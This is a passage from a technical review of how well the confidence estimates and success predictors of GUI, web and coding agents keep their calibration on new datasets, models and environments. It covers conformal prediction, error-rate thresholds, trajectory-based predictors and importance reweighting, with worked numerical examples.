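The highest correlation, 0.969, was between OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro for POINTS-GUI-G-8B. A developer who keeps the same open model can therefore expect a method that worked well on one kind of software to be among the better ones on another.

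The same score from the method can still correspond to a different accuracy on another dataset. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy is 88% on ScreenSpot-V2 and 15% on UI-Vision. If the datasets differed only in this base rate, a signal's AUROC would be the same on both, but clicks with a confidence of 0.90, calibrated on ScreenSpot-V2, would be right only 18% of the time on UI-Vision.

ARGUS reports ECE only within each dataset, so it does not measure this loss of calibration. The researchers first converted the scores to probabilities with a rising step curve fitted on a fifth of that dataset. Even then, some hidden-activation methods had an ECE above 0.40 on OSWorld-G, though none of these was the best in its family at ranking clicks. Kumar and colleagues attribute the high values to extreme scores and small calibration sets.

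The results for probes also depend on new labels. Kumar and colleagues trained each probe on labelled clicks from the same dataset they tested it on, and left transfer between datasets to later work. The stable ranking shows that a retrained probe will probably do well again, but not that an old probe will work on a new application. Transfer needs its own test, because probes trained on trivia questions did little better than chance on math word problems.

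### Closed models

The providers of the leading closed models do not release hidden activations, so methods that need them cannot be used. Token probabilities are also unavailable, because OpenAI withdrew them for its reasoning models, Anthropic never offered them, and Google disabled them for Gemini 3. These restrictions left only eight of the 27 methods.

The smaller number of methods does not explain the drop in correlation to 0.08. Among the open models, the same eight methods had an average correlation of 0.616 when only the model changed. But a correlation over eight methods is noisy, and the 12 values ranged from −0.76 to +0.88. The 95% interval for their average runs from −0.22 to 0.37, so a modest relationship is still possible.

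Stated confidence was the best signal on six of the 12 combinations of closed model and dataset, and the share of repeated clicks that landed near the original one was best on the other six. Neither signal was good on all 12. Gemini's stated confidence, when given together with its click, had an AUROC of 0.966 on ScreenSpot-V2, 0.817 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.636 on UI-Vision.

Gemini's AUROC of 0.966 needs checking. Of the clicks with recorded scores, 125 had high confidence and 95% of those were right, while the other 148 had zero confidence and 2% of those were right. Kumar and colleagues report that Gemini left out its confidence in about half of its replies and that they recorded those values as missing, which is hard to reconcile with scores for 273 of the 300 screenshots. If some missing values became zeros, the AUROC partly measures whether Gemini followed the required format.

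### Token confidence on consumer and professional software

*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) comes closest to testing calibration across applications. It compares two open models' accuracy with their average token probability over the whole reply. The last column gives the AUROC of coordinate entropy, a different signal that the paper introduces.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Average token confidence | Gap | AUROC of coordinate entropy |
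|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B, ScreenSpot-V2 | 94.5% | 0.952 | +0.007 | 0.596 |
| MAI-UI-8B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 49.4% | 0.939 | +0.445 | 0.790 |
| EvoCUA-8B, ScreenSpot-V2 | 91.0% | 0.875 | −0.035 | 0.803 |
| EvoCUA-8B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 35.2% | 0.833 | +0.481 | 0.857 |

MAI-UI-8B's accuracy fell by 45 points from consumer to professional software, while its confidence fell by only about one point. A correction fitted on ScreenSpot-V2 could not have prevented this mismatch, because average confidence there was already close to accuracy. Token confidence still ranked correct clicks above incorrect ones moderately well on ScreenSpot-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.72 for MAI-UI-8B and 0.76 for EvoCUA-8B.

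Some of the gap may come from replies without a usable click. Li and colleagues report a best possible selective accuracy for MAI-UI-8B that implies about 61% of the clicks they ranked were right. The model would still be overconfident by about 33 points relative to that 61%.

Averaging over the whole reply hides the uncertainty that matters most. These models write a coordinate as a string of digits, and a wrong hundreds digit moves the click 100 times as far as a wrong units digit. Coordinate entropy therefore weights the uncertainty at each digit by the digit's place value. For a three-digit coordinate, the score is

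$$c=-\frac{100\,H_{100}+10\,H_{10}+H_{1}}{111}$$

where each $H$ is the entropy at that digit, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. In one example, a correct click had an entropy of 0.19 at the hundreds digit and 2.29 at the units digit, while a wrong click had 2.06 and 0.27. A plain average over the digits made the correct click look more uncertain, at 1.41 against 0.92. With the weights, the values were 0.35 and 1.90.

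The weighted score ranked clicks better than the plain average for all eight models tested, on both datasets. Its AUROC was lower on the consumer screens than on the professional ones for every model, so good ranking doesn't simply follow high accuracy. The method needs access to token probabilities and a model that uses a fixed scale and writes each digit as a separate token.

The score is not a probability. An agent can refuse its least confident clicks without calibration, but the share of errors among the remaining clicks will depend on the application. Li and colleagues advise developers to monitor each application separately and to collect a new calibration set when the data shifts. They did not test how well a threshold from one application works on another.

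### How split conformal prediction works

Split conformal prediction gives each prediction a region that should contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In ARGUS, the region is a disk around the click that should contain the centre of the target.

To set the radius, a developer takes $n$ labelled clicks and measures the distance from each click to the centre of its target. If $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate, the radius is the $k$-th smallest distance, with

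$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

Suppose nine clicks missed their targets' centres by 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 22, 40, 180 and 700 pixels. For 80% coverage, $k=8$ and the radius is 180 pixels. For 90%, $k=9$ and the radius is 700. For 95%, $k$ would be 10, so nine clicks are too few to set any radius.

The guarantee requires the labelled clicks and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new click's distance is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that the region contains the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and, if there are no ties, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. The guarantee holds even if the model's own confidence is not calibrated.

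The guarantee is an average over all clicks, so 90% coverage could mean 99% on half the applications and 81% on the other half. It also doesn't limit the size of the region. For 90% coverage, the open models needed a radius of 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-V2 and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. A disk with a radius of 833 pixels covers about a quarter of a 4K screen, which is far too large for an agent to use in judging whether a click is safe.

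Scaling the radius by an uncertainty score gives smaller disks for clicks with low uncertainty and larger ones for the rest. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G, this reduced the average radius from 743 to 481 pixels. Kumar and colleagues say the reduction can be 40% to 60%, though the four examples in their main results are between 20% and 35%.

For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, the fixed-radius disks fell slightly short of their targets:

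| Intended coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|
| 95% | 92.6% |
| 90% | 88.4% |
| 80% | 79.5% |

Kumar and colleagues suspect a mismatch between calibration and test data, but they drew both from the same dataset by repeated random splits, which should make the two alike. The cause may instead be their formula, which uses the plain $1-\alpha$ quantile of the distances without adjusting for the new click. With 60 calibration clicks, a fifth of the 300 screenshots they used for Gemini on ScreenSpot-V2, this would select roughly the 54th smallest distance instead of the 55th. Expected coverage would then be 54/61, or 88.5%, almost exactly the coverage they measured for the 90% target.

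A real change of software would probably reduce coverage more. A radius of at most 269 pixels, fitted on ScreenSpot-V2, would cover well under 90% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, where 90% coverage required a radius of 833 pixels even for the most precise open model. The radii differ partly because the professional screenshots have a higher resolution. The standard conformal method does not detect such a failure, although some other conformal methods adapt to shift.

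### Limiting the share of wrong clicks

A developer may prefer to limit errors among the clicks that an agent carries out. To do this, *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) estimates uncertainty by sampling ten clicks for each instruction. Uncertainty is low if the samples gather in one region of the screen, and high if they spread over several regions or if two regions receive almost equal numbers of samples. The agent executes clicks whose uncertainty is below a threshold and passes the rest to a stronger model.

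The threshold comes from labelled clicks. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm counts the accepted clicks $n$ and the errors among them $X$, and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate:

$$R_{\text{upper}}=\sup\{R:\Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)\le X)\ge 0.05\}$$

This limit is the highest error rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. With 20 errors among 100 accepted clicks, the limit is about 28%. With 2 errors among 10, it is 51%, although the observed rate is the same. The algorithm selects the most permissive threshold whose limit is below the error rate the user will tolerate.

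Wang and colleagues tested six models on ScreenSpot-Pro with 100 random splits. The average error rate among accepted clicks stayed below the permitted limit, but the limits were high. The lowest limit reported for passing clicks to a stronger model was 34%, which allows about a third of executed clicks to be wrong, and one model, GTA1-7B, could not meet even a 42% limit. At the 34% limit, a system that passed Holo1.5-7B's uncertain clicks to Gemini 3 Pro was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for Holo1.5-7B alone and 53.3% for Gemini alone.

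The formal guarantee is weaker than it looks. The upper limit is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, but the algorithm tries every threshold and keeps the most permissive one that passes, without correcting for multiple tries. The guarantee also assumes exchangeable data. Wang and colleagues mixed all 23 ScreenSpot-Pro applications in both the calibration and test sets, when they could have calibrated on some and tested on the others. Their results don't show whether the error limit would hold for an application missing from the calibration set.

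### Stated confidence after a long web search

Web agents face a further difficulty because an answer may depend on dozens of pages. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, to search the live web, then give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts.

Both models were very overconfident. When the better one gave a confidence of 90 to 94, it was right only 53% of the time. Almost no answers with a confidence below 70 were right. Above 95, accuracy was more than twice the overall average, which was about 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The confidence scores were wrong as probabilities but useful for ranking answers. The instructions may have added to the overconfidence by telling the agent to assume that every question had an answer and never to report finding none. Xuan and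 colleagues found that search itself can also raise confidence in wrong answers.

Ou and colleagues used the ranking to decide when an agent should try again. Using 500 questions from another dataset, SailorFog-QA, they chose the lowest confidence threshold at which the accepted answers were more accurate than the overall average by a set percentage. They applied this threshold to BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, allowing up to ten attempts per question.

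| Method | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 51.1% |
| Majority vote of ten attempts | 47.5% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 59.9% |
| Retry from scratch below the threshold | 52.1% | 51.6% | 41.3% | 59.2% |
| Average attempts when retrying | 3.76 | 2.32 | 5.67 | 3.43 |

The threshold remained useful on the new questions. With far fewer attempts, it matched or beat a majority vote in three of the four cases and came within a point in the fourth. But this is a modest kind of transfer, because the method only requires more confident answers to be right more often, and an unsuitable threshold mainly wastes attempts. An agent deciding whether to submit a payment would need to know how often answers above the threshold are right, and Ou and colleagues do not compare that rate between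 the datasets.

Nor does the experiment isolate unfamiliar websites. The agents could visit any page on the web, and the questions changed along with the pages.

### No calibration test on held-out websites

There appears to be no published test that fits an agent's confidence estimates on one group of websites and measures their calibration on another. Suitable data has existed since *Mind2Web* (2023), a collection of recorded web tasks with three test sets:

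| Test set | Tasks | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 252 | The task, on websites seen in training |
| Cross-website | 177 | The website, in a familiar domain |
| Cross-domain | 912 | The whole domain, such as services |

Researchers still use these sets, but to measure success. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), for example, reports success rates on all three. *ComputerSD* (2026) trains an agent on some desktop applications and tests its success on tasks in the Chrome browser and tasks that span several programs.

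Other studies evaluate confidence estimates but hold out something other than screens or websites. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) calibrates automatic judges of web-agent runs and tests them on new groups of tasks or on an agent excluded from calibration. Calibration improved the Brier score for the excluded agent in all eight judge-agent combinations. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) predicts failure from 2,183 runs by five models, including runs on 136 live websites, and notes that its AUROC scores do not show whether the predictions are calibrated.

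A developer could test the effect of unfamiliar websites directly by fitting a confidence estimate on Mind2Web's training websites and comparing its ECE, Brier score and AUROC on each of the three test sets. A larger ECE on the cross-website set than on the cross-task set would suggest that the unfamiliar site caused the difference, if the tasks were similarly difficult. The test would cover single recorded steps, not whole runs. It would also need many websites, because one confusing menu can cause the same error in every task on a site, so results from a hundred tasks on five sites may be a poor guide to a sixth.

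## Applying a success predictor to new tasks and new agents

A success predictor is trained on labelled runs. A new environment has none yet, so a developer may want to reuse a predictor fitted on other tasks or on other agents' runs. Researchers have tested both kinds of reuse on whole runs. In the clearest case, a reused predictor ranked runs as well as one fitted on the new tasks, but its probabilities were about 50 percentage points too high.

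### How Holistic Trajectory Calibration works

Zhang and colleagues call their logistic regression on 48 token-probability features Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). To compute the features, HTC summarises the probabilities within each step, for example by their average and spread, and then compares the summaries across the run. The features fall into four groups:

| Group | Features | Example |
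|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Change in average token confidence from the first step to the last |
| Position | 14 | Average token confidence in the last step |
| Stability | 10 | How much token confidence varies within a typical step |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps |

For example, if the average token confidence at each step of a three-step run is 0.90, 0.70 and 0.80, the change from first to last is −0.10 and the largest drop is −0.20. A longer run still produces 48 features.

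The regression turns the features $x$ into a probability of success:

$$c=\sigma(w^{\top}x+b)$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per feature, $b$ is the intercept, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The full version uses all 48 features. The reduced version penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. It kept an average of 5 to 23 features, depending on the dataset.

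Such a small model suits agent studies, which usually have few labelled runs. With 100 to 400 training runs on SimpleQA, HTC had lower and steadier errors than neural networks that processed the token probabilities directly.

The most useful features differed between datasets. On GPQA, features from the first and last steps received most of the weight, while on SimpleQA the weight was spread over several groups of features. Weights fitted on one dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

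### From one set of questions to another

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4.1 agent that wrote Python code to search the web and do calculations. They collected up to 500 runs on each dataset. A second language model marked the answers and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. The researchers then fitted HTC on one dataset and applied it unchanged to others.

The table compares the reduced version with the same method fitted on the target dataset. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and MATH500 has competition mathematics problems.

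| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE: reused | ECE: fitted on target | AUROC: reused | AUROC: fitted on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
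| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

Four of the six reused predictors were about as good as predictors fitted on the target, or only slightly worse. The other two had Brier scores of 0.330 on GPQA and 0.349 on Humanity's Last Exam, both worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity between the tasks. HTC's features had similar distributions on SimpleQA and HotpotQA, and MMLU-Pro and StrategyQA both require short answers in a fixed format. Humanity's Last Exam requires longer, open-ended reasoning.

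Success rates offer a simpler explanation. If a predictor's confidence is too high throughout and varies little between runs, its ECE is the distance between its average confidence $\bar c$ and the success rate $p$, and its Brier score is approximately

$$\mathrm{BS}\approx(\bar c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

For the MMLU-Pro predictor on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.349 − 0.504² is 0.095, which implies that about 10% of the runs succeeded and that the average confidence was about 0.60. Similar calculations give a success rate of about 40% on GPQA and between 70% and 90% on the other five datasets. All four successful transfers were therefore between datasets with fairly similar success rates, and both failed transfers were to much harder datasets.

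### Why the ranking survived and the probabilities did not

In a logistic regression, the ranking of runs depends only on the weighted sum of the features, $w^{\top}x$. The intercept $b$ raises or lowers every score without changing their order. A predictor can therefore have suitable weights for a new dataset and still give probabilities that are far too high.

To lower a confidence of 0.60 to 0.10, the intercept would have to fall by 2.6. The table applies this change to three invented runs:

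| Run | Reused predictor | Intercept lowered by 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Run A still ranks first and run C last, so the AUROC is the same in both columns. But an agent that proceeds at a confidence of 0.50 or more would attempt all three tasks using the probabilities in the first column and none using those in the second. To find the right shift, a developer needs to know roughly how often runs succeed in the new setting.

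The predictor's confidence fell on the harder questions, but by much less than the success rate. On MMLU-Pro, about 85% of runs succeeded and the predictor was well calibrated, so its average confidence must have been about 0.85. On Humanity's Last Exam, its confidence was about 25 points lower, while the success rate was about 75 points lower.

The ranking that remained was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.645. Even the predictor fitted on Humanity's Last Exam had a Brier score of 0.090, about the same as predicting a 10% chance of success for every run. Its very low ECE came mostly from matching the base rate.

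Other source datasets gave very different results on the same exam:

| Fitted on | ECE on Humanity's Last Exam | AUROC on Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.129 | 0.645 |
| GPQA | 0.233 | 0.562 |
| StrategyQA | 0.245 | 0.604 |
| GAIA | 0.387 | 0.547 |
| SimpleQA | 0.389 | 0.576 |
| MATH500 | 0.403 | 0.591 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.504 | 0.645 |

The predictors fitted on HotpotQA and MMLU-Pro ranked runs equally well, but the HotpotQA predictor had the lowest ECE and the MMLU-Pro predictor had the highest. A developer could not have used AUROC to choose between them. The success rate on the source dataset would not have been a reliable guide either, because StrategyQA and MMLU-Pro had similar success rates, yet the MMLU-Pro predictor's ECE was twice that of the StrategyQA predictor.

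A predictor does not always rank successes above failures as well after transfer. The SimpleQA predictor's AUROC fell by 0.077 on GPQA, and a predictor fitted on GPQA had an AUROC of 0.505 on StrategyQA. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, the predictor transferred from MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam had an ECE of 0.457 and an AUROC of only 0.545.

### One predictor fitted on seven datasets

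If a single source dataset is unreliable, a mixture might work better. Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC on about 3,450 runs from all seven question sets and tested it on GAIA, a held-out set of 165 tasks for general assistants. Many of these tasks need long plans and several tools.

| Predictor tested on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability in the last step | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
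| HTC fitted on knowledge questions, all features | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
| HTC fitted on reasoning questions, all features | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| HTC fitted on GAIA, reduced | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| HTC fitted on all seven datasets, reduced | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

The pooled predictor had a lower ECE than the one fitted on GAIA itself, but a worse Brier score and AUROC. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the ECE and describe the pooled predictor as a possible universal reliability layer for agents. Its Brier score of 0.245 supports a more modest conclusion, since it is barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

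The difference in ECE is also small for so few tasks. If 165 predictions fell evenly into five bins, a perfectly calibrated predictor would still have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. The predictor fitted on GAIA had only about 130 training runs in each round of cross-validation, so the pooled predictor's advantage may come from having about 25 times as much data.

Pooling did improve the ranking. A reduced predictor fitted on GPQA alone had almost as low an ECE on GAIA, 0.134, but its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. GPQA's success rate was probably close to GAIA's, which would explain the fairly good calibration.

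All seven training datasets consist of questions with short answers, and GAIA tasks also require a short answer. The agent searched and ran code to find those answers, so these results are weak evidence about agents whose success depends on changing their environment, such as by editing a company's files or placing orders on a website.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, applied HTC to agents that work in a Bash command line, an SQL database or a Python interpreter. They refitted it for each combination of model and environment, and also fitted an internal probe that averages the model's hidden activations at the end of each action. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

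| Environment | Runs that succeed | HTC: ECE | HTC: AUROC | Internal probe: ECE | Internal probe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 33.5% | 0.095 | 0.743 | 0.070 | 0.814 |
| SQL | 71.3% | 0.052 | 0.743 | 0.055 | 0.842 |
| Python | 51.0% | 0.044 | 0.655 | 0.028 | 0.711 |

Across the three models Mammen and colleagues tested, HTC's ECE was between 0.020 and 0.107 and its AUROC between 0.575 and 0.800. The features therefore remain useful outside question answering when a developer can refit the weights. They did not test a predictor fitted in one environment on tasks from another. If a predictor fitted on the SQL tasks kept the same average confidence on the Bash tasks, it would be overconfident there by about 38 points.

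### From familiar agents to a new one

Developers change an agent's model or software more often than they change its tasks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor built for this situation to make benchmarks cheaper. The predictor estimates an agent's result from a partial run and stops the run once the result seems clear.

The predictor consists of two ensembles of decision trees, one for success and one for failure. Their inputs include counts of actions, error messages, test results and the text of the run so far. On benchmarks with published solutions, the predictor also measures how closely the agent's work resembles the solution. Platt scaling turns both outputs into probabilities. The system stops the run as soon as either probability reaches a threshold and records that ensemble's prediction as the result.

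Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, they held out one language model at a time. TerminalBench has 89 command-line tasks. Its agents differ both in their model and in their scaffold, the software that passes commands and feedback between the model and the computer. For each TerminalBench test agent, they removed from the training data either every run with the same model or every run with the same scaffold. The table shows how often the predictions of success were right.

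| Threshold | SWE-bench Verified, new model | TerminalBench, new model | TerminalBench, new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 61.4% |
| 0.85 | 90.9% | 81.8% | 69.0% |
| 0.90 | 92.1% | 82.7% | 77.0% |

Each prediction had a probability at or above the threshold, so a calibrated predictor would be right at least that often. With a new scaffold and a threshold of 0.85, the predictor's accuracy was at least 16 percentage points too low. Shi and colleagues suggest that the predictor relies on the timing of steps in a run, such as when the agent tests its work, and that the scaffold sets this timing. A new model in a familiar scaffold changes the timing less.

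Predictions of failure didn't show the same weakness. At a threshold of 0.85, they were right 91.8% of the time with a new scaffold and 88.0% with a new model, although the system made fewer than half as many with a new scaffold.

Some of the overconfidence may come from the stopping rule, under which the system acts on the first probability above the threshold. If the probabilities fluctuate from step to step, the first one to cross it is more likely than usual to be an overestimate. This could happen with familiar agents too, and it doesn't explain why new scaffolds did worse than new models.

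The predictor was tested on new agents, but its training data included other agents' attempts at the same tasks, so it could learn which tasks were hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that this knowledge alone can produce a high AUROC. A developer with a new agent and new tasks would lose that advantage.

### Large errors for particular agents

An average over many agents can hide a large error for one of them. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) looked for such errors in a predictor of the same design, but without the features based on published solutions. Cao used 4,989 runs by ten coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and a stopping threshold of 0.95. Holding out one agent at a time, Cao compared the predictor's confidence when it stopped a run with how often its predictions were right.

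| Predictions | Number | Confidence minus success of the prediction | The same, after correcting for the agent's base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all agents | 2,465 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Success, GPT-5-mini | 235 | 0.186 | 0.142 |
| Failure, all agents | 357 | 0.106 | 0.042 |
| Failure, Claude Opus 4.6 | 41 | 0.111 | 0.105 |

Predictions of success looked well calibrated on average, but for GPT-5-mini, 22% of them were wrong even though their average confidence was about 0.97. A developer who trusted the threshold would have expected at most 5% to be wrong.

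The correction in the last column uses each agent's true success rate, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Even with that information, it removed only a quarter of the error for GPT-5-mini and almost none of it for Claude Opus 4.6. It seems to have worked much better for failure predictions overall, but nearly all of that improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro. Every recorded run by that agent had succeeded, so all 25 predictions of failure for it were wrong. For the other nine agents, the average error was about 0.04 before the correction and did not fall afterwards.

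Holding out a different agent each time also changes the training data and therefore the predictor. To separate this effect from differences between agents, Cao trained a predictor on eight agents and applied it to the remaining two, repeating this for all 45 possible pairs. After the base-rate correction, the median difference between the two agents' errors was 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure. Both were below 0.05, the threshold Cao had set in advance for evidence of broad differences between agents.

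Two errors persisted whichever agents were in the training data. The predictor was overconfident about success for GPT-5-mini by a median of 0.14 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.16), and overconfident about failure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.11 (interval 0.05 to 0.15). For GPT-5-mini, the error grew with a stricter threshold, from 0.11 at 0.90 to 0.17 at 0.975.

These intervals may be somewhat optimistic. Cao picked the two cases from 20 combinations of agent and prediction type because their errors were large and consistent, then tested them further on the same runs. Selecting cases this way tends to exaggerate the size of their errors. The repeated tests also shared most of their training data, so they were not independent.

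The errors did not replicate on TerminalBench, where Cao trained and tested predictors on 29 models in one scaffold. The predictor never reached the threshold for predicting success on a GPT-5-mini run, so its error there could not be measured. It predicted failure 45 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and was overconfident by 0.06, but the interval ran from −0.11 to 0.26. That is compatible with no error and with an error twice as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified.

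Cao found no mechanism behind the two errors, so there is no way to tell in advance which new agent will have a similar error. A small average error across earlier agents therefore doesn't justify using an old threshold on a new agent. Cao recommends checking the predictor's calibration on each new agent before relying on it to stop runs.

### Confidence trained on the outcomes of whole runs

A developer can train the agent to estimate its own chance of success instead of using a separate predictor. Hathidara did this with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. In each round of training, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. The outcome of each attempt was the label for every confidence the agent gave during it. The reward penalised the squared error of each confidence, as Damani and colleagues' reward did for single answers. Variants of the method added small rewards for spreading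 out the confidences or gave successes and failures equal weight.

The agent was trained and tested on separate tasks in ALFWorld. Four versions reduced its ECE over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Hathidara points out that much of this reduction came from learning the base rate. The agent succeeded in about 20% of its runs, but failed runs lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. Average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

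A constant forecast of 5.7% would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The four trained versions had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best was only modestly better than the constant forecast and the worst was no better.

The first three steps give a fairer test, because long failed runs don't dominate them:

| First three steps in ALFWorld | Untrained agent | Trained versions | Constant forecast at the base rate |
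|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.277 | 0.051–0.133 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 | 0.161 |
| AUROC | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 | 0.5 |
| Success among the most confident 10% of steps | 49% | 56%–66% | 20% |

Training therefore improved discrimination as well as the average level of confidence. The trained versions were better at recognising hard tasks, but not measurably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task. In one check, the untrained agent at its most predictable setting gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. The trained versions had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 at that step, before receiving any feedback on an action.

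An agent that has learned ALFWorld's base rate could be badly underconfident elsewhere. The trained versions' average confidence in the first three steps was between 0.10 and 0.19. If it stayed in that range in an environment where half the runs succeeded, the agent would be underconfident by 31 to 40 percentage points. Training also taught the agent which household tasks are hard, but this may not help it much in predicting which purchases or software repairs are hard.

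Hathidara did not test either possibility. The paper describes its results in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, as transfer to a second environment, but the agent was trained again there. The results therefore show that the method can work in more than one environment, but not whether confidence trained in one stays calibrated in another. Success in TextWorld rose from 15% to 26%, and the agent became better at telling successful attempts from failed ones in the first few steps. A comparison with an agent trained only to use the right output format could not show that the confidence reward caused these improvements.

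A third experiment, in the simulated online shop WebShop, was inconclusive because fewer than 2% of runs succeeded with or without training. To test unaided transfer, a researcher would have to run the ALFWorld-trained agent in TextWorld without further training and measure its ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

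## Checking and recalibrating confidence in a new environment

A developer who moves an agent to a new environment has labelled runs from the old one and, at first, only unlabelled tasks from the new one. Researchers have several methods for correcting confidence before anyone knows which of the new runs succeed. They developed most of these methods for classifiers and population surveys, and few have tried them on agents.

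### Reweighting the old cases

Importance weighting makes old labelled cases stand in for new ones. Each case counts in proportion to its density ratio $w(x_i)$, which is how many times as common that kind of input is in the new data as in the old. Among cases with a given score, the estimated accuracy on the new data is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

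In the earlier example, familiar and unfamiliar cases all score 0.80. Suppose the old data has 40 familiar cases, 38 of them right, and 40 unfamiliar ones, 26 of them right, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If familiar cases make up only a fifth of the new data, the weights are 0.4 for familiar cases and 1.6 for unfamiliar ones, and the estimate is (0.4 × 38 + 1.6 × 26) / 80 = 0.71. This is the true accuracy after the shift, so the weights have removed the gap caused by the covariance between $w$ and the success rate.

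Estimating the weights takes inputs from both settings but no new labels. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat p(x)$ of being new, the input's weight is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$. With 80 old and 80 new inputs in the example, the 56 familiar inputs include 16 new and 40 old ones, so each gets a weight of 16/40 = 0.4. The 104 unfamiliar inputs include 64 new and 40 old ones, so each gets a weight of 64/40 = 1.6.

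Weighting costs precision, because the heavily weighted cases dominate the result. A rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$\hat n=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

The 80 cases above have an effective sample size of about 59. The effective sample size shrinks far more when old and new inputs barely overlap. If only 2 of 100 old cases are unfamiliar but 80% of the new ones are, each of the two has a weight of 40 and the effective sample size is about 3. With familiar cases right 95% of the time, the estimated accuracy would be 19%, 59% or 99%, depending on whether none, one or both of those two cases were right. If the old data had no unfamiliar cases at all, no weights could help. *KMM-CP* (2026) gives the formal condition that any input that can occur in the new data could also have occurred in the old.

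Agents could easily violate this condition. A classifier might recognise a new website by its logo and give every page a probability of 1 of being new, which would make the weights infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues had this problem with one of their classifiers, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. They also point out that if the whole shift comes from one simple variable, the weights need to depend only on that variable. If an airline agent starts to receive more refund requests, its developer could therefore weight old runs by type of request, provided the new refund requests are like the old ones.

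### Corrections fitted on harder data

*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, the source of some of the ImageNet figures above, prepares for harder data in advance. The method fits one correction to the ordinary held-out images and another to a difficult selection of them, with ten wrong predictions for every right one. It then averages the two sets of corrected logits. The weight on the ordinary correction is

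$$\alpha=\frac{\text{average confidence on the new data}}{\text{average confidence on the old data}}$$

For temperature scaling, this means taking a weighted average of the two values of $1/T$. Suppose the ordinary temperature is 1.25 and the difficult one is 5, so that $1/T$ is 0.8 and 0.2. If average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.60, then $\alpha=0.75$, the weighted average is 0.65 and the new temperature is about 1.5.

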